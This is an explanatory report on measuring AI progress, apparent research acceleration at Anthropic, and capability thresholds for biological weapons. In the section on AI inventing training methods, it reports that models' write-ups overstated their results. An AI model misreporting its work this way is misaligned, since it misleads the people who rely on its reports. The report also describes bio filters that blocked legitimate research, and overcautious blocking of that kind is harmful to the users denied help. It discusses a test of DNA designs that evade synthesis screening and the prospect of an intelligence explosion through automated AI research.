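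Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right independently and with the same probability, its expected score is that probability raised to the tenth power.

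| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They could also make abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

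Not all sudden jumps in ability have been traced to scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that such jumps can be predicted. They gave weaker models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when models without that training would start to succeed. In some cases, the predictions held for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

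A harsh score, which gives no partial credit, may be the right one for someone watching for danger. Attack code with one wrong character may not run, so harm can begin abruptly even though the underlying skill grew smoothly. Partial credit can show that growth while the harsh score is still near zero and there is time to prepare.

### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' scores rose about 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. METR's time horizons also seemed to grow faster that year, doubling every four months instead of every seven. The two measures are built in different ways and appear to confirm each other, though Lewis suggests that the same distortion may have affected both.

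*Reasoning models*, which work through a problem in text before answering, arrived in late 2024. Around that time, researchers also released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks these models do best. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The index may have started rising faster partly because people had begun to test models on their strengths.

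METR's collection also mixes two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single steps in software work, and most of the rest require many steps in a row. Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% adds 5 percentage points on a one-step task, but on a ten-step task it raises the chance of success from 35% to 60%. A model improving at a constant rate would therefore seem to speed up once it had mastered the short tasks, and Lewis finds that the trend does bend at about that point. This would also explain why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR rescored the model's failures on easy tasks as successes, since METR had fitted a single curve to both kinds of task.

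Epoch AI had checked its result against other measures and found the speed-up in a set of mathematics benchmarks but not in WeirdML. Lewis reads this as consistent with a distortion, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, but calls the whole case "far from conclusive". A real acceleration caused by reasoning models would produce much the same data. Neither explanation fits the timing well, since the break that Ho and colleagues found comes several months before those models appeared. Fitting the index separately to older and newer benchmarks would be a useful test, but Lewis didn't try it and warns that with so little data, even a real change might not show up.

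So the speed-up may well have happened, but the two charts are weaker evidence for it than they look. If both depend on a shift from easy tests to multi-step ones, they should count as little more than one observation.

### What rank order is enough for

Lewis's argument leaves the order of the models mostly unchanged, and that order is fairly robust. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index built from a different set of benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The order is less reliable among models with similar scores. In late 2025 the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the original scale, which was less than five months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured.

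An analyst can make many claims from the order of scores alone, such as that a new model is the most capable yet, or that it does better than 90% of skilled adults on some task, which is all that DeepMind's 2023 grades required. Order and dates are enough to measure how far one developer is behind another. If a rival takes eight months to match a leading model's score, the lag is eight months regardless of how much ability a point represents. Order is also enough to tell whether a model has reached a threshold fixed in advance.

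*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* advises against reading benchmark scores as a fraction of the way to AGI, treating a rise in scores as a major speed-up, or extending trend lines. By that standard, GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that AI was more than halfway to AGI. The advice on trend lines seems too strict for predicting the next score, but it is sound for predicting when AI will become dangerous, since neither scale has a point marked as dangerous.

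People can still compare some gaps without a unit. Lewis observes that the United States is clearly closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, although nobody has a unit of democracy. Similarly, the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-5 was plainly larger than the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Such judgments fail when the gaps are similar in size, as in most comparisons between one new release and the last.

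For questions about danger, Lewis recommends tracking things that have their own units instead of general ability. Someone worried about hacking could follow the number of incidents, the price of insurance against them and the results of cybersecurity tests. For AI as a whole, Lewis thinks economic figures are the least bad summary, though they may rise too late to give much warning. Extrapolating them also requires care. A commenter who liked revenue as a measure noted that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

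## Telling steady progress from acceleration

A trend gives a reliable lead time only if its pace stays the same. Suppose a warning sign lies 20 points below a dangerous level on an index that rises 10 points a year. The index would reach the dangerous level two years after the warning sign, or one year after it if the pace doubled. People therefore worry more about *acceleration*, a lasting rise in the rate of progress, than about any single new model.

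AI can do AI research, so each advance could speed up the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the extreme case, in which AI takes over the research and software improves too fast for society to adapt. This could happen without new chip factories. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated research would compress many years of progress into months. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more work. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI adds research labor faster than discoveries get harder.

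### A jump and a new trend look the same at first

Suppose the index has risen 10 points a year for several years. Then a developer makes a change that either lifts the index by 5 points once or doubles its yearly rise to 20 points.

| Time since the change | Old trend | One-off jump of 5 points | Doubled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | +2.5 | +7.5 | +5 |
| 6 months | +5 | +10 | +10 |
| 1 year | +10 | +15 | +20 |
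| 2 years | +20 | +25 | +40 |

After three months the one-off jump looks more alarming than the doubled slope, and after six months nobody can tell them apart. Even at nine months they differ by only 2.5 points, which is easy to miss if each score could be off by 3 points and a new model comes out only every few months. If danger begins 20 points above the starting score, the doubled slope reaches it after a year, about when the difference becomes clear, so waiting to be sure uses up all the lead time.

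Knowing what caused a change helps distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. Training an unusually large model produces a jump by bringing forward gains that would have come later. Progress stays faster only while something continues to drive it, and some causes run out. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the rapid growth since 2024 would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, took up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

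A total can also grow at an increasing rate when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

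### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which includes internal benchmarks, the new model represented about six months of progress in two months.

Anthropic's estimate of the new pace depended heavily on where it assumed the trend had changed. If the change came at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times the old pace. If it came one model later, at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times. The second estimate covers only two months, so it mostly measures how good one model was.

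Todd considered four explanations. First, Mythos Preview might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up with its rivals. Second, the model might have used an unusually large amount of computing power. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Third, AI might have learned general planning and error-correction skills that carry over from tasks lasting weeks to tasks lasting months. Fourth, AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress had tripled in speed.

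Todd doubted the last explanation because the estimated productivity gains were too small. Mythos Preview could not have helped much with its own development, and staff said the earlier Opus 4.6 had made the typical researcher only twice as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that even with Mythos Preview, researchers' true productivity was about 1.6 times what it would have been without it. Todd calculated that this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic also attributed the advance to human research and said the models available at the time had given no significant help.

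Todd thought the most likely explanation was a fluke or a larger training run, and said the next one or two big releases would be a test. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was already back on the old trend. That fits a one-time jump, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could speed it up.

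In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. The released models continued to fit that view for months, and the evidence against it came from models that Anthropic had not released.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its assessment on November 5. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the study. With the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. It took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes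 that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it extends to real work. AP (2026) reported it more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems twice as quickly.

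| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as would have taken nearly two at the old rate. The low end of the range in the second row implies hardly any acceleration. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to public benchmarks than other companies' models.

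METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the speed-up. But it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the first rise in late 2025. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so the public can't follow the rest of the inference. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

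METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

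Readers therefore depend on METR's judgment and independence. Bot Mutiny lists several facts relevant to both. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

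*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

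The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can say with confidence whether the true figure was above 2.

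### Other lines through the same points

The day after Cotra's article, LessWrong contributor dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. dprkay accepts that a jump alone doesn't fit the data, but finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and training the next one takes months, so dprkay also tried delaying the change of slope until ten weeks after Mythos Preview first became available inside Anthropic. The new slope was then 1.69 times the old one.

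These fits would be hard to tell apart for a long time. On the invented index, METR's single change of slope would add 19 points in a year, while a 5-point jump followed by dprkay's slope would add about 21. The lines would not cross until 22 months after the change. Which fit is right hardly matters for predicting next year's scores, but it matters more for explaining the past year. If a larger model produced part of the gain all at once, less of the gain can be attributed to AI assistance.

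dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. That would be more worrying than a constant 1.9, since it would mean the pace was still rising. But dprkay also warns that the scores may be too noisy to support any of these lines. And of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment, two mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor, and another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted except to say that it did not involve AI.

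The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes that Anthropic's speed-up is the same one OpenAI had earlier. The pace of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, which nostalgebraist credits to the training of reasoning models. That doubling came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once. The best models are not improving four times as fast as before 2024, as they would be if coding agents had added a second doubling for the whole field.

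This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers and its view that causes other than AI helped start the rise. It doesn't rule out AI as the reason the pace has stayed high, which is what METR's 80% refers to. A second doubling at OpenAI, with no new training method to explain it, would count against nostalgebraist's explanation. If OpenAI's slope stays the same while its researchers use agents as heavily as Anthropic's do, the case that AI is the main cause would be weaker.

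### Asking the staff

*Uplift* is how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than without it. The simplest way to estimate it is to ask them. Anthropic used a staff survey of this kind to support the claim in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR reviewed the report in May and found the survey nearly worthless as evidence about risk. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its wording could sway people. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

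METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see. METR's main objection was that the report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR judged that something like this speedup was happening. METR did agree in May that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

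The productivity gains reported in surveys have risen quickly. In February 2026, the median Anthropic researcher reported being twice as productive with AI. In April, staff who answered an optional, informal poll reported being four times as productive with Mythos Preview, on average. Cotra reports that by November, staff informally estimated that they were about twelve times as productive. METR has found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and heavy users may be the most eager to respond.

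Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the April figure would require Anthropic to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having none but getting four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, from every technical employee in each hour that passed. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. If staff overstated their gain in November by the same factor that Greenblatt's estimate implies for April, the twelve would shrink to about five. That would still be a threefold rise in about half a year, though nobody knows whether the bias stayed the same.

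Counting output avoids asking for opinions, but output can grow faster than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One of METR's *Notes* argues that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase implies at least a twofold uplift. Another found that when earlier AI agents' code passed automatic tests, maintainers would still have rejected about half of it.

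Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes a more direct measure, in which Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large gain on work that matters for AI research, but a model speeding up code can measure its own success at every step.

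### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than two times if it has doubled the pace of progress. Better models come from better software and from more computing power, and in the calculation AI speeds up only the software part. Suppose software normally provides half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve x times as fast, where

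0.5 + 0.5x = 2

so x = 3. If software normally provides two-thirds, x is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of labor when the computing power for experiments is fixed. Making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast would then require 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner. This is close to the twelvefold uplift that staff report, which Cotra takes as some confirmation.

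A small change in the assumptions removes this agreement. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff reported. If so, even a true twelvefold uplift could not have doubled the pace, and something else must explain much of the speed-up. A smaller speed-up also requires much less uplift. If the pace has risen only by a factor of 1.4, as in METR's figure for all developers, the first two steps of the calculation give an uplift of about 3.

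By the same calculation, AI's uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old pace, because ideas get harder to find and a company can't hire people much faster than before. Progress keeps accelerating only if uplift grows more than that. Cotra thinks it easily could, since each better model would speed up work on the next, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

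Experts disagree about how likely this is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted a rapid takeoff in *AI 2027*, gives more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, puts the chance at about 20%. Both agree that even a 20% chance calls for serious planning.

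### Whether AI can do the inventing

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested more directly whether AI can do AI research. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The AI agents could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's performance gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

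This was a demanding comparison, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and many human research projects fail. A human team with the same instructions and budget might also have fallen well short. The comparison also covered only one method. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". People could still choose the ideas while AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but this division of work limits the uplift. If finding ideas takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI does everything else instantly, the researcher works at most five times as fast.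 For a tenfold uplift, the work that only people can do must take no more than a tenth of their time. Experiments that take few resources might loosen this limit by letting a team try ten mediocre ideas in place of one good one.

### Counting solved mathematical problems

Mathematics offers evidence independent of benchmarks and of what companies disclose about their staff. Nobody could have trained a model on the answer to an open problem, and mathematicians considered the famous ones important long before AI could solve any. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a research version of Claude is therefore strong evidence that AI has become very good at mathematics. But one proof can't show whether progress is speeding up, and even a count of solved problems could mislead.

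AI could solve 30 of 100 famous open problems in six months, after years of solving none, without its progress having accelerated. An open problem is either solved or not, so the count stays near zero until models are good enough and then rises quickly. If those 30 problems needed between 60 and 65 points on the invented index, a model rising at a steady 10 points a year would solve all of them in six months. The count would also rise if companies used more computing power on famous problems.

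Such a count would also be a poor guide to a slowdown. At the same rate, the other 70 problems would run out in 14 months, and the number solved each year must then fall even if AI is still accelerating. Measuring how hard the newly solved problems are would be a better way to judge pace, but there is no agreed scale for that.

### When surprise is evidence

A forecast recorded before the results are known defines what steady progress should look like. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach a median of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of about 15 to 40 hours. In February, with ten months left, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, half the median forecast.

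If the forecast of 24 hours was on track, the best model should have been at about 7 hours by then. But the measurement was too uncertain to contradict it. Cotra also had other reasons to revise the forecast. Agents had completed some precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. In March she guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

By November, the reported figure was about a work week, although METR had by then changed the tasks. That is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. Reaching it did not require any new acceleration. At the pace METR estimated for models since 2023, in a revision also published in January, the previous record of five hours would grow to about 35 hours in a year. The January forecast was too low mainly because growth had already been faster than the older estimates showed.

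The pattern of misses over time is more informative than the first miss. After a one-off jump, a forecast based on the old trend stays wrong by the same amount, 5 points on the invented index. If the slope doubles, the error is 5 points at six months, 10 at a year and 20 at two years. The error also grows under steady progress if the forecaster chose too low a slope to begin with. One can tell these two cases apart by applying the forecaster's method to earlier years. If it would have underestimated progress then too, the method is at fault. If it worked well until a certain date and has fallen further behind since, the pace has probably changed.

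METR's November assessment estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 2, which forecasters had apparently again failed to predict. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR said that a factor near 1.3 would not surprise it, so Greenblatt's forecast may still be nearly right.

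*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people revised their forecasts after the assessment. Mowshowitz made only minor changes and was surprised that others were surprised, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their minds a great deal in November were right to do so but had misjudged the earlier evidence.

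## Deciding when a capability has become dangerous

A developer either releases a model or doesn't, so someone has to turn gradual progress into a yes-or-no decision. Time horizons and general scores have no level marked as dangerous, so developers use capability thresholds, which they define separately for each kind of harm.

### From a harm to a trigger

To set a threshold, a developer names a harm, describes the ability that would enable it, chooses tests for that ability, and decides which results trigger which safeguards. Biology is the most developed example. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the lower one, CB-1, concerns weapons that are already known.

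Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The description must include the user's background because a model that saves an experienced virologist a week may be useless to a beginner.

Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes.

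| Test | Result Anthropic treats as notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology exercises | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past the checks of gene-synthesis companies | Meeting every criterion for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic considers these scores together with the opinions of specialists who tried to plan attacks with the model's help, and none of the marks is itself the threshold. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" CB-1 and treats the model as if it had. The resulting safeguards include software that checks conversations as they happen, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

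The link between the ability and the tests is the weakest part of the method. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that a design that passes would work biologically. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the documents it reviewed. Results from these benchmarks are easy to compare across companies and years, but a model that answers questions well may not be able to guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

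### The companies' frameworks

The biology thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) resemble Anthropic's.

| Company | Threshold for helping less skilled people | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help with known weapons | CB-2: can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons |
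| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level: enough help for people with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm | None for biology |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and also during development if the model is rated Critical. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" on its tests below the dangerous level, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level.

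Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, had the strictest consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

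Any company is free to pause, so the clarification gives outsiders little to rely on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since a pause by one developer does little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a few months later. But the old promise was also useful regardless of what rivals did, because it fixed the consequence before anyone knew the test results, when the developer had less reason to find that a model fell just short of the threshold.

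### Training compute as a cruder line

Legislators needed a threshold they could write into law without first agreeing on tests. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for both the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. But under both laws, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model determines whether the strictest rules apply to it.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, though it can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must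 also publish and follow a safety framework.

A common approximation for the number of operations is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the learned numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European line. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10²⁵ and is above it, although the two models would be almost equally capable.

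Setting the threshold by the computing power used to train a model has a large advantage. The developer knows the figure before training starts, so nobody has to wait for test results or argue about what they mean. But the figure is a weak indicator of what the model can do. As training methods improve, models below the threshold become able to do what once took far more computing power. A small model trained on specialized virology data may be more dangerous in biology than a large one trained without it. The figure also leaves out the computing power a reasoning model uses while it works on an answer. Training compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide who has to run safety tests, but a poor substitute for the tests.

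### From "below the line" to "cannot rule it out"

The easiest way to show that a model is safe is to give it a task that is clearly easier than the harmful act. A model that fails the task can't do the harmful act either. The developer learns much less from a pass, because many harmless models would pass too. As models improve in small steps, they pass these easy tests one at a time, so a developer can run out of failures to cite as evidence of safety even if no single model was alarming.

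Anthropic reached that point with known weapons in May 2025. Its Frontier Red Team recalls that the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* recorded the company's similar decision to treat that product as High in biology and chemistry.

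The same thing happened with the threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below it, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Under Anthropic's original policy, tests were supposed to warn of a capability threshold while a model could still be scaled up sixfold before reaching it. In October 2024 the company conceded that its methods couldn't predict that margin with confidence. It thought this posed little risk as long as capabilities improved smoothly, and added that it might need numerical predictions later.

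When it is unclear whether a model has a dangerous capability, assuming that it does is sensible if the response disrupts little, and filtering conversations is far less disruptive than halting training. But filters also block legitimate research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false positives, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology. If the original filters were that much too broad, many biologists lost access to harmless help.

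### The verdicts on novel weapons

CB-2, the higher threshold, concerns weapons that nobody has made before. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic assessed several models against CB-2 in 2026 and reached the same conclusion for the four below.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 |
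|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Not crossed; only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Not crossed |

The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. Specialists rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a web search) to 4 (the level of a world-leading expert). Nobody has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the other gave it a 0.

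In a separate exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists, and each biologist worked with someone skilled at using language models. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This looks a lot like language models making up for missing expertise, though the task was defensive and the teams didn't carry out their plans.

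Anthropic decided against classifying Mythos 5.1 as CB-2 because the model repeatedly showed the same weaknesses. It rarely had new ideas, made overly optimistic plans and presented guesses as figures, and it took an expert to notice these problems. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the decision but finds that it depends too heavily on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also criticizes Anthropic for not having a third party check the biological findings. One automated test may have understated the model's ability, because the human competitors had, by the reviewers' estimate, two to ten times the model's resources.

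Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives two reasons for judging the model to be below the threshold. The first is that it differed little from Mythos 5.1. On its own, this reasoning can never detect a gradual rise. Suppose the threshold is 100 points and assessors clear any model within 5 points of one they have already cleared. Models that each gain 4 points could go from 80 to 104 in six steps and pass every time. The second reason is that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This reason is better because it does not depend on the previous verdict, though it would no longer apply if a later model overcame those weaknesses.

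Anthropic also changed the threshold while its models were approaching it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that CB-2 used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The revision took effect on May 26, 2026. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, it would have been hard to describe the model this way and still conclude that it was below the threshold.

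Anthropic says the new wording matches the actual threat more closely, and the old phrase, "significantly help", was vague. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new definition considers only whether AI can replace scarce experts and ignores any other way it could help someone make a novel weapon. For example, a model might help a team that already has one expert finish in a year instead of five, without replacing anyone.

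These verdicts had less practical effect than the dispute over them suggests. Anthropic restricted dual-use biology research on the public versions of all four models, although it had judged that none of them reached CB-2. When it was unsure whether a model had reached CB-1, it treated the model as if it had. When it was unsure about CB-2, it officially concluded that the model had not reached the threshold but still added safeguards.

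### Whether the tests would catch a sudden change

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another planning exercise, which Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that without the model, participants would have needed 15 working days to produce what they did in 16 hours. The corresponding estimate for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

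Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic never said which higher number would have changed its mind, so the decision comes down to "vibes". Mowshowitz expects that at some point a model will bring a step change, or someone will find a way around the weaknesses, and doubts that this method will detect either in advance.

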